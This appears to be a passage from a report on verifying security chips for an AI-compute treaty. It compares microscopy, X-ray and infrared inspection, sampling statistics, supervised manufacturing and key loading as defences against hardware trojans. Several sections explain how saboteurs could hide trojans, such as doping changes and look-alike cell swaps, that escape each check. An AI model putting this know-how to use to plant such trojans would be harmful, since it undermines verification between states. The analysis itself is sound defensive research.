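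Becker and colleagues accepted that a dedicated laboratory setup might reveal the doping, but thought this impractical for a chip with millions of transistors. A Japanese team, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), soon showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that it could be done on a small scale. They polished a test chip down to the contacts, the metal plugs that touch the silicon, and photographed them with an electron microscope, whose beam charges the surface. A contact on a large conducting region draws in replacement electrons, stays at a low voltage and looks bright, while one on a small region charges up and looks dark. Because the doping determines the size of the region, the team could tell apart all four combinations of doping in the transistor and in the silicon around it.

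Distinguishing all four combinations takes four times the magnification, and therefore up to 16 times as many pictures. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that a small AES circuit of about 15,000 gates would fill 77 pictures at the lower magnification, which implies up to 1,232 at the higher one. Their chip was made at 180 nanometres, so its contacts were large compared with those on newer chips.

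Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, write that a scanning electron microscope cannot detect a doping change. This is true of the images laboratories normally take, but not of those Sugawara's team took. Dorschel and colleagues accept that the technique exists, but expect that good images of an entire chip would be costly and hard to obtain. Microscope makers are still refining the technique. In October 2026, Johnson, Arnold and colleagues, a team from Zeiss and Infineon, reported in *Passive Voltage Contrast for Dopant Calibration* that the contrast depends very strongly on the microscope's settings. It seems fair to say that doping changes can be detected in a chosen part of an older chip, such as the random number generator, but that detecting them across a whole modern chip is unproven.

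A laboratory would probably need separate chips for the two inspections, because photographing the cells from the back requires etching away the silicon, and reading the doping requires grinding the metal off the front with the silicon still intact.

### Time, equipment and newer nodes

Each of the four chips in the 2023 experiment took 23 to 53 hours under the microscope, for areas of one to two square millimetres. The detection programs needed another two to five hours. The 2026 method took 20 hours on a laptop to find the vias at 28 nanometres, plus two to four hours of an analyst's time to check the cell patterns. A laboratory can reuse those patterns for other chips from the same library. Equipment is the larger expense. Karadağ and colleagues say that the machines for preparing and imaging chips cost millions of dollars and are used mainly in national security and supply-chain work.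 The United States and China can easily afford them, but many smaller parties to a treaty could not.

Imaging time rises steeply as features shrink. If $A$ is the area, $p$ the width of a pixel and $\tau$ the time the beam spends on each pixel, one layer takes

$$T = \frac{A\,\tau}{p^2}$$

before any allowance for overlap. At 130 nanometres a pixel of about 25 nanometres may be enough for the finest layer. One square millimetre then comes to 1.6 billion pixels, which at two microseconds each take 53 minutes. At 14 nanometres the pixels have to be about one nanometre wide, and the same area takes 23 days and fills a terabyte of storage. A security chip of ten square millimetres would occupy one microscope for more than seven months, for a single layer. Several microscopes could share the work if each had its own sample, and the upper layers go faster because their wires are wider.

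Public research has also fallen behind manufacturing. Many papers on reverse-engineering chips don't state the node. Karadağ and colleagues found that those that do mostly cover nodes from 180 down to 28 nanometres, the newest of which dates from about 2010. Only four deal with the fin-shaped transistors that the industry adopted around 2012, and none with the type that began to replace them around 2022. Intelligence agencies may be well ahead of published research, but a government can't easily reassure a rival with a method it won't describe. Published methods are not always dependable either, since Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 30 sets of tools or data that researchers had released.

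All of this favours making a treaty chip on an old node. A root of trust does modest computations, so it could be made at 90 or 65 nanometres, though it would be somewhat slower and use more power. An open PDK would also help. Karadağ and colleagues argue that researchers can lawfully publish pictures of a chip only if both its design and its PDK are open. If both were open, the two governments could release their mosaics and let anyone repeat the comparison.

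### What a clean result proves

If a laboratory has photographed every layer of a chip and traced each difference from the layout to fill or dust, it knows that this chip had the layout's cells and wires, down to the smallest detail visible in the pictures. If the layout has also passed the two comparisons on paper, the chip's logic corresponds to the RTL that the reviewers read. The chip could still contain look-alike cells if the designers did not exclude them, altered doping if the laboratory did not check for it, or a trojan in any memory or analogue block whose drawings the inspectors never reviewed.

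The result doesn't cover data that the factory writes into the chip after making it. In Earl Grey, this includes the life-cycle state, the root key and the public keys that the boot ROM trusts. Two chips with identical layouts can differ in all three, so one might accept firmware that the other would reject.

The inspection also destroys the chip, so no one can install the one that passed. The chips that go into data centres are others from the same production run, and *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could use a separate mask to put a trojan in only a few of them.

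## Checking the chips that will be used: sampling and non-destructive inspection

Because dissecting a chip destroys it, inspectors can either dissect a random sample and infer something about the rest, or examine every chip with a method that leaves it working. Sampling is good at catching large-scale cheating but very poor at catching a single altered chip. Non-destructive methods are either too slow to use on many chips or too coarse to show individual gates.

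### How many chips to dissect

Suppose a delivery contains $n$ altered chips, and inspectors select each chip for dissection with probability $p$. Any one altered chip escapes with probability $1-p$, and all of them escape with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that inspectors examine at least one is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one altered chip is about 63% if the delivery contains a thousand of them, but only 1% if it contains ten. (A footnote in their paper gives the formula for this chance and the correct 63%, but mislabels the formula as the probability that no altered chip is sampled.) They also suggest that laboratories might photograph only some of the sampled devices. If laboratories photographed one in ten, only one device in 10,000 would be checked for changes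 visible only under a microscope, and the chance of catching at least one of a thousand chips altered in this way would fall below 10%.

The table shows the chance at one in a thousand, and what inspectors would have to do for a 95% chance.

| Altered chips | Chance at a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Rate needed for a 95% chance | Chips destroyed out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% | 950,000 |
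| 10 | 1% | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.03% | 300 |

If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the delivery holds a hundred thousand chips or ten million. In the 2023 experiment on four chips, photographing the lowest layer alone took at least 23 hours per chip. At that speed, one microscope could photograph that layer on 300 chips in under ten months, but would need nearly 700 years for 259,000.

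Laboratories also miss things. If a laboratory that dissects an altered chip notices the change with probability $d$, the chance of catching the cheat becomes

$$P = 1-(1-pd)^n$$

If $d$ is one half, inspectors would have to dissect 52% of the delivery to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one of ten altered chips. If $d$ is one quarter, even dissecting every chip would give them only a 94% chance.

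Even this formula is optimistic, because it assumes that misses are independent, as when dust happens to cover the altered cell. A laboratory that doesn't check doping will miss a doping trojan in every chip it opens, so $d$ is zero and a larger sample doesn't help. Inspectors can estimate $d$ by secretly adding chips that should fail. *ZTEE*, an article by the blockchain research company Flashbots, proposes this as a way to catch lazy inspectors. The estimate applies only to the kinds of alteration present in the added chips.

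Inspectors who dissected a few thousand chips out of a million would very probably expose a hidden training run that relied on thousands of altered chips, but they would probably miss a single altered chip used to steal a model. Harack and colleagues write that a single modified part inside the protected boundary around a group of AI chips could read large amounts of unencrypted data. They consider it infeasible to guard against this by inspecting finished hardware.

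Repeating the draw helps if the altered chips stay in place. Drawing one chip in a thousand four times a year for five years would raise the chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips from 1% to 18%. That is still low, and a thief might need the chip for only a week.

### Choosing the sample after delivery

Sampling works only if nobody can predict the sample. A foundry that knew which chips would go to the laboratory could make sure those chips were clean. If inspectors took their sample at the factory, the Prover could swap or alter chips on the way to the data centre. It is therefore safest for inspectors to choose the sample after the chips are installed.

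The Prover would first declare the serial number of every installed chip. The two states would then pick chips to inspect using a random number that neither controls, generated by the same exchange of commitments as the constants in a joint design. Inspectors would collect the chips before anyone could replace them. The random draw also protects the Prover, since the Verifier can't use inspections as an excuse to open the machines that interest it most. The Prover could erase the keys and data from each selected chip before handing it over, because erasing them doesn't change the circuits.

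The rules would also have to cover broken chips. AI hardware often fails in ordinary use, so a Prover could avoid an inspection by claiming that the selected chip had failed and been scrapped. To prevent this, the states could require the Prover to keep all failed chips for inspection and could treat any missing chip as altered.

A dissection can also end in a dispute that nobody can settle. Flashbots points out that a laboratory can dissect a chip only once, and that its photographs don't show which chip they came from. A dishonest Verifier could present pictures of a trojan it had made itself. Flashbots suggests that microscopes might sign their own images, but then the two states would have to trust the microscope's own root of trust. It seems simpler for engineers from both sides to confirm the chip's identity by watching it sign a fresh challenge, and then stay with it until the last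 layer has been removed.

### X-rays

X-ray ptychography gives the most detailed images of a chip's interior without stripping its layers. A narrow X-ray beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps, and a detector records how the sample scatters the beam at each step. Because the steps overlap, each part of the sample contributes to several recordings, and software uses this redundancy to compute an image that fits all of them. Software then combines scans from many angles into a three-dimensional map of the transistors and wires.

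The current benchmark, published in 2024, is a map of part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. According to EPFL's *X-ray world record*, the researchers used the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron. Synchrotrons are ring-shaped particle accelerators the size of a building, and few exist. Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that collecting the data took 40 hours, and that a brighter beam could in theory reduce this to one.

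That picture covers only a tiny part of a chip. The apparatus recorded about 14,000 resolution elements a second, or two billion in 40 hours, which is enough to image a cube about 5 micrometres on a side. Covering one square millimetre of chip would take 40,000 such cubes. Imaging them all would take over 180 years at 40 hours each, and more than four years at one hour each.

American intelligence agencies have long wanted much faster imaging. Their research arm, IARPA, funded a programme called RAVEN, and USC Viterbi's *Novel X-Ray Technique Maps Microchip in 3D* (2017) describes one team's aim of imaging a square centimetre in 25 days at a resolution finer than 10 nanometres. For a layer 5 micrometres deep, that would require about 16,000 times the rate of the 2024 map, even after allowing for the target's coarser resolution.

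Older chips are easier to scan because their features are larger. If elements of 25 nanometres are small enough for a chip made at 130 nanometres, a given volume contains 244 times fewer of them. Scanning one square millimetre would then take about nine months at the 2024 rate, or a week with the brighter beam. Inspectors could also scan only the most sensitive circuits, such as the noise source.

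The chip has to travel to the synchrotron and back, and someone could swap it on the way. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, calls this the "evil courier" problem and adds that X-ray ptychography would not reveal a change in doping. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the chip still works after so much radiation.

### Can anyone verify a leading-node chip without destroying it?

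In 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that even a state with extensive resources probably couldn't inspect a chip with tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying it. They knew of no non-destructive technique for imaging the transistors in such a chip.

This is too pessimistic about resolution. Flashbots gives the actual spacing of features in a 2-nanometre process as 45 nanometres for gates and 20 for metal lines, so a picture with 4-nanometre resolution could distinguish them. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2025) also lists the non-destructive imaging of fully intact dies among the advantages of X-rays. However, that describes X-ray microscopy in general, and a 5-micrometre cube is much smaller than a whole die.

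The claim still holds for whole chips. A large AI processor covers about 800 square millimetres. Even at one hour per cube, a single beam would need more than 3,600 years to scan it, and the result would not show the doping. But scanning speed can improve quickly. The 2024 method collected data 170 times faster than earlier work. A second improvement of that size, on top of the brighter beam, would cut the time to about 21 years for an AI processor and about three months for a leading-node security chip of ten square millimetres.

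Harack and colleagues conclude that, whatever the exact limit, rival states can either build leading-node chips cooperatively or design the verification system so that they don't have to trust any leading-node chip.

### Infrared light

Infrared inspection is far cheaper and can be used on every chip. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, where an ordinary camera sensor still responds faintly. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer in Singapore, uses this overlap in a method called IRIS ("infra-red, in situ"). He removes the infrared filter from a digital camera, shines 1,070-nanometre light through the back of a chip, and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layer. Only about a hundredth of the usual signal gets through, so an exposure takes several seconds.

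The chip can stay on its circuit board during inspection, so inspectors can photograph the chip that will sign the reports. This removes the need for a courier and the gap between checking a chip and using it.

The drawback is low resolution. Huang's sharpest picture has pixels about 1.1 micrometres wide, which is close to the limit for this light. A typical logic gate made at 28 nanometres is about 0.8 micrometres tall, shorter than one pixel. An inspector can count the memories, oscillators and input/output pads, and can measure a memory to within a few rows or columns even on a chip made below 10 nanometres. In areas of ordinary logic, only the texture is visible. Flashbots says the picture shows where the transistors are not, because it reveals the metal that fills the empty space.

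The work is easy to automate. *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024), a post on Huang's blog, describes a machine that photographs a chip in patches 0.8 millimetres wide and joins the images. A chip 4 millimetres on a side needs at least 25 patches. If each chip took five minutes, a million chips would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 42 people. Inspectors could therefore set $p$ to 1, and the result would then depend on $d$.

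For a large trojan, $d$ might be high. Flashbots notes that a trojan that waits for a secret 64-bit value needs more than 100 gates to recognise it. If each gate is about 0.8 micrometres square, 100 of them together would fill a patch about 8 micrometres, or seven pixels, across and would show up in what should be empty space, but a careful saboteur would scatter them. Other changes add no gates. Swapping two look-alike cells disabled the privilege checks in a simulated Ibex processor, and that swap would leave the infrared image practically unchanged.

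Huang therefore wants to combine the camera with self-tests. In an ordinary self-test, a chip runs known inputs and returns a checksum, but a trojan could recognise the test and supply the right answer. Huang would mix data left over from normal operation into the checksum. To fake the answer, the trojan would have to keep its own clean copy of that data, and each extra bit needs a storage element and a few gates. Huang roughly estimates that at 28 nanometres, a few bits would force a change of several square micrometres. That is only a few pixels in the camera's image, and Huang says designers may need further measures to keep the extra gates from spreading out. Flashbots considers proving a trojan's minimum size an open research problem.

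Infrared inspection also conflicts with tamper protection. The back of the chip has to be bare, so it can't be covered with epoxy or wire mesh, and an attacker can shine an infrared laser through the exposed silicon. Inspectors could photograph the chip and then seal it, but later inspectors would see only the seal. To address this, engineers from both states could attend the inspection and sealing, then dissect a random sample of the sealed chips.

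### Designing a chip for inspection

A treaty chip could be much easier to inspect than the chips Huang photographed if it were made on an older process, which would help both infrared inspection and electron microscopy. If gates grow in proportion to the node, a gate made at 130 nanometres is about 3.7 micrometres tall, or three pixels, so infrared light could show the outlines of single gates. Flashbots estimates that the same chip can cost 20 times as much at 130 nanometres as at 28, with power and speed five to ten times worse. Larger features are also easier for an attacker to probe.

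Designers can also leave a saboteur less room to hide a trojan. They can fill gaps in the logic with working cells that take part in the self-test, so that replacing them changes the checksum. They can also avoid circuits with unused internal states. For example, a common controller design gives each of its $n$ steps a separate storage bit, which leaves almost $2^n$ unused combinations in which a trojan could hide information.

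An FPGA, a type of programmable logic chip, is largely a grid of repeated cells. Its owner decides what circuit the cells will form by loading a configuration file after delivery, so the foundry doesn't know which cells will hold a key and can't easily wire a trojan to them in advance. The two states could even use a fresh random number to rearrange the circuit on each chip. The regular grid would also help inspectors, who could compare each cell with its neighbours, although an alteration repeated in every cell would pass that comparison.

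However, some of an FPGA's circuits are not programmable, and a trojan in the one that loads the configuration file could read or change the whole design. The Prover could also load a different file, unless a fixed circuit checked the file's signature first. Inspectors would have to verify that fixed circuit by the other methods, because it would itself be a root of trust. An FPGA is also larger and slower than a dedicated chip with the same function, and it uses more power.

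### The example of Baochip-1x

Huang has tried several of these ideas in products. An earlier device, Precursor, ran its processor in an FPGA. *Baochip-1x* (Posch, 2026) describes a newer security chip based heavily on that design. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the chip at 22 nanometres. According to Huang's own account, *Baochip-1x* (bunniestudios), a company called Crossbar designed most of the chip for its own use. Huang advised Crossbar on open-source strategy and in return was able to place five open processor cores in unused space on the silicon.

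The RTL is public for everything on Baochip-1x that computes on data. The closed parts include the bus framework that moves data around the chip, the USB interface circuit, the clock generator, the voltage regulators and the input/output pads. Huang argues that these are effectively wires, because whatever enters at one end should come out unchanged at the other. Users can test this from outside, but Huang concedes that such tests can't rule out a backdoor. A treaty chip's keys might cross the bus, and a bus that misbehaved only after a secret trigger would probably pass the tests.

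The chip also contains a closed Arm processor, which Crossbar wanted as the safer commercial choice. The Arm and open processors share memory and peripherals, and a switch determines which one runs. A Verifier would have to establish that the Arm processor was off and would stay off.

Huang made the chip compatible with IRIS, so an owner can image its circuitry through the back of the chip. At 22 nanometres, the owner can count the memories and compare the arrangement of large blocks with the published floorplan. The owner can also roughly estimate how densely the gates fill each region, which is useful because the logic area of a modern 22-nanometre chip can be more empty space than gates, leaving plenty of room for a trojan. The owner can't see individual gates, the upper wiring or the doping.

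The owner has no public layout to compare with the picture either. According to bunniestudios, open process design kits covered only nodes from 90 to 180 nanometres when Huang began advising on the project, and a 22-nanometre chip would be far more capable and cost-effective. Huang chose to release a partly open chip rather than wait, because economically competitive, fully open chips might take more than a decade.

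Owners can at least compare their chips with one another. *Хакеры на DEF CON бесплатно получат 27 тысяч железных ключей безопасности* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the DEF CON hacker conference would give away 27,000 security keys built on Baochip-1x, and *DEFCON 34's Badge Had a Hackable Open-Source Chip* (Vedhathiri) describes the conference badge that used the chip. If a foundry had altered one chip in a hundred, about 270 keys would differ from the rest. Owners who pooled their infrared pictures might notice a large alteration, but they would not notice one that was present in every chip.

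Two governments could remove some of these weaknesses by paying for their own chip. It would not need a second, closed processor, and they could write an open bus for it. They would still need TSMC's permission to publish a 22-nanometre layout, unless they moved to an older node with an open PDK.

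## Who would manufacture the chips and under whose supervision

Inspectors who dissect a sample of finished chips will probably miss a handful of altered ones, so the two states would also want a say in who makes the chips and who supervises the work. They could use one foundry in a third country, supervise a production line together, each make their own chips from the same layout, or divide the manufacturing between foundries. Whichever they choose, supervision needs to be closest when each chip gets its secret key, because someone who copies a key doesn't have to alter the chip.

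### Why an old factory is enough

A factory from the early 2000s could make a root of trust, because the chip can be slow and small. Earl Grey runs at 100 megahertz, and a treaty chip might sign only one report an hour. The full Caliptra subsystem has about 1.6 million gates. At 130 nanometres, a simple gate covers about 5 square micrometres, so the gates would take up roughly 8 square millimetres. Memory and wiring might bring the chip to 15 square millimetres.

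The same factory could not make an AI processor, because the chip would be far too big. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, or 20 billion gates at four transistors each. At 130 nanometres, these would cover about 100,000 square millimetres, more than the area of three of the 200-millimetre wafers common in old factories. TSMC fits them into 814 square millimetres with a far denser process.

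Existing factories have enough capacity to make the chips. A 200-millimetre wafer holds nearly 2,000 chips of 15 square millimetres. If three quarters of them work, making one for each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted would take about 13,500 wafers. A commercial factory often processes more than that in a month. The two states could reserve a production line or even buy an old plant, whereas a leading-edge plant would cost them $20 billion or more. According to *ASSURE* (2020), the cost of manufacturing chips rose fivefold between the 90- and 7-nanometre nodes.

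An old node would be much less suitable for a guarantee processor that has to encrypt all of an AI chip's traffic. At 800 gigabits a second and a clock speed of 100 megahertz, the processor would have to encrypt 8,000 bits per clock cycle, which would take 63 AES circuits working in parallel. The states might keep the keys and signatures on an old-node chip and leave the high-speed encryption to a newer one. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald et al., 2016) suggests a way to use an untrusted fast chip, which produces a proof with each result for a slower trusted chip to check. This catches wrong results, but the fast chip could still leak the key it was using while producing valid proofs.

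Earl Grey 2 would need some changes before a factory could make it on an old process. OpenTitan chose resistive memory for the chip so that companies could make it on recent processes. Fewer old factories offer resistive memory, so the states might have to combine Earl Grey 2's cryptography with its predecessor's flash memory.

### Who would have to collude

A saboteur needs access to the chip and enough knowledge of it to hide a change. People at different stages of production have different amounts of each, so they can do more damage together. The NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025) scores groups of conspirators from 0 to 10 by the risk that they insert a hardware trojan. A designer, a manufacturer and an integrator (who combines the blocks of the design) score 10 together. A designer and an integrator score 8,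 and a manufacturer and an integrator score 6. The scores only rank the groups, and an analyst with different priorities could assign different ones.

Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer most dangerous because a designer knows the chip well enough to choose a trigger that testers will almost never hit by chance. When a design is published, everyone has that knowledge, including the foundry. NIST's ranking therefore probably understates the danger from the manufacturer of a treaty chip.

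The study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency allows a rough estimate of how much more dangerous. Sisejkovic and colleagues score the effort $E$ of inserting a trojan tailored to the design, and its possible impact $I$, as

$$E = \frac{\kappa}{\tau}, \qquad I = \tau\,\delta$$

where $\kappa$ runs from 1 to 5 with the difficulty of working out what the design does. The value of $\tau$ is 1 in a trusted workplace and 2 in an untrusted one, and $\delta$ is 2 if the saboteur can work on the design directly and 1 otherwise. An outside design house with the RTL scores 0.5 for effort and 4 for impact. A foundry that has only the layout has to reverse-engineer it, so its effort rises to 1.5 for the same impact. If the RTL is public, the foundry's effort falls to about 0.5 as well. Supervision good enough to make the foundry a trusted workplace would raise the effort to 1 and halve the impact.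 These are crude scores, but they suggest that a published design needs a supervised foundry more than a secret one does.

Sisejkovic and colleagues also describe how people along the whole supply chain could conspire. An employee of the chip's owner reveals what the chip is for. The design house adds a trojan, in this case a circuit that shuts the chip down on a radio signal. The assembly plant hides an antenna in the package, and someone at an aircraft company installs the chip in a particular plane. They think such cooperation may be more likely than a lone saboteur. They know of no confirmed trojan in a chip in use, though a company that found one might keep quiet about it. The best-known suspected case, a Syrian radar that failed to warn of an air strike, rests on speculation.

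None of the protective techniques reviewed in the study comes with a formal guarantee. The study estimated that the missing research would take 155 person-years, nearly half of it on automatic reverse engineering of finished chips. Cyberagentur, which commissioned the study, has since started a larger programme on provable IT security. It announced contracts with five companies (Cyberagentur, 2025) and puts the funding at about 42 million euros over four years.

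### Four arrangements

The table compares the four arrangements before any inspection of the finished chips.

| Arrangement | Who could alter chips | Whose help they would need | Secrets exposed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One foundry in a third country | Foundry staff or the host government | Nobody's | Little beyond the treaty chip itself | One set of masks |
| A line watched by both sides | Foundry staff | An inspector's, or a gap in the surveillance | The foundry's recipes and perhaps other customers' designs | Inspectors and a reserved line |
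| Separate production from one layout | Each state, in the chips it makes | Nobody's | Process details that the two foundries must share | Two sets of masks and two matching processes |
| Manufacture split between foundries | The first foundry in the transistors, the second in the upper wiring | The other foundry's, for changes that span both parts | Process details that pass between the foundries | Transport, alignment and more defective chips |

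Making the chips in a neutral third country offers less protection than it seems to, because foreign intelligence services can still infiltrate companies there. The Swiss firm Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. Journalists revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the firm and weakened its machines. If one foundry made every treaty chip without supervision, whoever controlled a few of its employees could alter chips for both sides.

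Joint supervision makes it harder to tamper with the chips during manufacture, but it also lets foreign inspectors learn the foundry's valuable process recipes. The foundry's other customers won't want a rival government's engineers near their wafers either. A separate production line in an old plant exposes much less, since its recipes are decades old.

If each state made its own chips, no inspector would have to enter a rival's factory. But foundries have different spacing rules and transistor models, so one plant would have to copy the other's process closely for both to use the same layout. In the 2000s, IBM, Samsung and Singapore's Chartered matched their processes so that a customer could send one layout to any of them. An American and a Chinese plant could do the same at an old node if both governments licensed the exchange. Laboratories could then compare chips from the two plants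 directly. If each state installed only its own chips, however, the Verifier would again depend on signatures from a device that the suspect had built. The states could swap chips or put one of each in every machine, but either choice creates new problems.

Splitting manufacture between two foundries is an older idea. One makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and the other adds the upper layers. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe this as a way for a company to use an advanced foundry without showing it the whole circuit, and say experts still dispute how secure it is. For a treaty chip the main benefit disappears, because the first foundry can read the missing connections in the published design. The second foundry can still photograph the transistors before it covers them. Logic locking, which adds gates that make a chip work only with a secret key, also loses its main benefit when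 the design is public. At least 70% of the locking schemes that Sisejkovic and colleagues reviewed were already vulnerable to some attack, and a foundry with the public RTL could attack them even more easily.

The best choice is probably to combine third-country manufacture with joint supervision, so that both states monitor a production line reserved for these chips. A saboteur would then have to get past inspectors from two hostile states, and neither state would have to open a factory on its own soil to the other's inspectors.

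### A supervised production run

Production would begin with the masks, which deserve more attention than they get in Aarne and Petrie's list of measures for such a factory. A chip made at 130 nanometres needs about 30 masks, which together print every chip in the run. The shapes on a mask are usually four times larger than those on the chip, and mask shops already have machines that compare a mask with its design file without damaging it. Each state could bring its own machine to check the masks. This check would also expose the doping trojan that Becker and colleagues described, because separate masks determine where each kind of doping goes.

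Because the foundry edits the layout before anyone makes the masks, each state should repeat those edits independently and check that its mask file matches the foundry's. Inspectors then put the approved masks in cases that carry both states' seals. The inspectors have to stay with the masks afterwards, because the foundry could substitute another mask for just a few wafers.

Aarne and Petrie propose locking foundry equipment to the treaty chip's design where possible, so that a machine would need a representative's permission to make anything else. The printing machine is the obvious candidate, because it could reject any mask not on an approved list. The lock is software, though, and the machine's manufacturer may know how to bypass it. Inspectors would also need to keep out tools that can alter a circuit without a mask, such as the focused ion beams that engineers use to repair prototypes.

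Cameras would run throughout, and each bloc would have at least one inspector at each site at all times. Covering every hour of the week takes about five people per post. The eight sites (a mask shop, a foundry, a packaging plant, four test sites and a site for loading keys) would therefore need about 80 inspectors from the two blocs. That is a small expense for a treaty between great powers. Aarne and Petrie also propose checking the backgrounds of factory staff for links to intelligence agencies.

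The wafers take about three months to go through the foundry. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) explains that a saboteur who wants to add circuits must either find a big enough gap in the layout or make one by moving other circuits. Moving circuits can upset the chip's timing, break the foundry's design rules and delay the run. Designers can leave few gaps, and inspectors can treat any unexplained delay as a warning. Neither measure helps against a trojan that adds no circuits, such as a change in doping.

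Inspectors could also remove a few wafers at random when the transistors are finished but not yet covered, so that a laboratory can photograph them without dissolving packages or grinding away metal. Records from the fabrication machines may provide further evidence. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a NIST event where an IBM engineer discussed tracing chips with data that a plant collects during fabrication.

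Someone other than the manufacturer would test the finished wafers. NIST's white paper treats testing as critical because a corrupt tester can let any number of bad chips through. OpenTitan has already had some outside testing, but the tester, Fraunhofer AISEC, used customised firmware from lowRISC. A treaty's testers should write their own test firmware, since firmware supplied by someone else could steer them away from a flaw.

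Aarne and Petrie would assign the chips from each production line to test sites at random. Suppose one of four test sites is corrupt and a saboteur has altered all 25 wafers in a batch. If the batch goes to a single site, the saboteur has a one-in-four chance that it will be the corrupt one. If inspectors draw a site for each wafer separately, the chance that all 25 go there is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{25} \approx 10^{-15}$$

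A saboteur who alters a single chip still has a one-in-four chance of success, and even an honest site may pass the chip if the trojan activates only on a secret trigger.

The packaging plant then seals the working chips. Each should carry an electronic serial number that the foundry wrote into the silicon. According to nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, every company that handles a chip can sign the serial number when passing the chip on, leaving a record from factory to data centre. Laboratories can also detect an opened and resealed package by examining its bonds, materials and surface damage. The inspectors have to account for rejected chips too, or an altered chip could leave the plant as scrap.

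Finally, the chips are shipped in tamper-evident packaging and assigned to customers at random, so a state can't order the batch it has corrupted. It will still receive some altered chips by chance, and it can find them by trying its secret trigger on each. But if its rival takes half the output, that rival will receive about half the altered chips, and it is the party most eager to dissect them.

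Aarne and Petrie conclude that a saboteur would have to corrupt several machines unnoticed and rig the random draw so that the altered chips reach a corrupt test site, and that those chips would then have to escape the final sample. They think this would be extremely difficult even for a few chips. Their argument depends on the safeguards failing independently, and a host government could weaken several at once if it controls the foundry, the test sites and the staff, so it would be wise to put the test sites in other countries. Aarne and Petrie also propose publishing the whole procedure and rewarding intelligence agencies that manage to defeat it in authorised trials.

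Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reach a similar view from a survey of attacks between design and manufacture. They find no single technique gives enough protection, so they recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest for the chips whose corruption would do the most harm. A root of trust would surely be in the top tier, since checks on everything else in the machine depend on it, while ordinary commercial checks could be enough for a fan controller. They also want neutral bodies to do the verification and factory data to be shared without revealing trade secrets. Both would make it easier for a foundry to accept inspectors.

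### Loading the keys

If a technician has copied a chip's private key, the Prover can use the copy to sign false reports on a laptop, even if the chip itself is flawless. Dissecting the chip would not reveal that the key had been copied.

In 2015 The Intercept, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that British and American intelligence had stolen large numbers of SIM card encryption keys from the manufacturer Gemalto, often by intercepting files on their way to phone companies. Gemalto confirmed that it had suffered sophisticated attacks but denied that anyone had taken keys in bulk.

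The obvious precaution is for each chip to generate its own secret, mix in a random number from each state, and release only the public key, so that no such files ever exist. Earl Grey 2 already supports something similar, since one of its device secrets includes a seed from the chip's owner. Under a treaty, the Verifier, rather than the Prover, could supply that seed.

Loading the keys might then go as follows. Engineers from both states place a tested chip in a fixture with no network connection. The chip runs firmware that both states have compiled from the same source, because firmware that runs at this stage can read or leak the new secret. Each state in turn connects its own small device, which enters that state's random number directly into the chip and erases its copy. Neither device handles the other state's number. The chip mixes both numbers with the output of its noise circuit,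 computes its keys and displays the public key. Both states record it beside the chip's serial number and sign the entry. The engineers then set the chip to its production state and send it a fresh challenge to confirm that it signs with the registered key.

A Prover that had rigged the noise circuit might still try to learn the Verifier's number by bribing the Verifier's engineer or bugging the device. Both would be much harder than copying a file, and the Verifier could make the attack even harder by choosing its devices at random each day from a large stock.

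The register needs as much protection as the chips. Someone who could add an entry wouldn't have to steal a key, because they could generate one on a laptop and register it to a chip that doesn't exist. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* points out that one company often does several of these jobs. Intel designs and makes its own secure processors and also runs the service that certifies their keys. The foundry that makes treaty chips should not be able to register keys. Every entry should require both states' signatures, and the number of entries should equal the number of chips that left the room.

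At ten seconds a chip, this work would take about 2,800 hours for a million chips, or 12 days with ten stations running continuously. The engineers can watch all ten stations, but they can't watch every one of the hundreds of steps in the foundry.

### Foundries that could do it

The open security chips now on sale have close ties to Taiwan. Nuvoton (2024) announced its OpenTitan chip from Hsinchu, and TSMC makes Baochip-1x. OpenTitan's timeline doesn't name the plant or process node for Earl Grey, and treaty inspectors would need to know both before anything else. Taiwan has ample capacity on old nodes, and its engineers already know these designs. But China claims Taiwan and the United States arms it, so it could hardly serve as a neutral manufacturing site.

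Three foundries have open process design kits, which would let the states publish the chip's layout. SkyWater's kit is for a 130-nanometre process that it runs in Minnesota. SkyWater also makes chips for the Pentagon, so China would have little reason to trust it. Efabless, which organised public production runs on this process, closed in 2025, though smaller firms have since started offering them. GlobalFoundries, an American company majority-owned by an Abu Dhabi fund, has opened a 180-nanometre kit and has plants in the United States, Germany and Singapore. IHP, a German public research institute, has an open 130-nanometre kit, but its pilot line is much better suited to prototypes than to making millions of chips.

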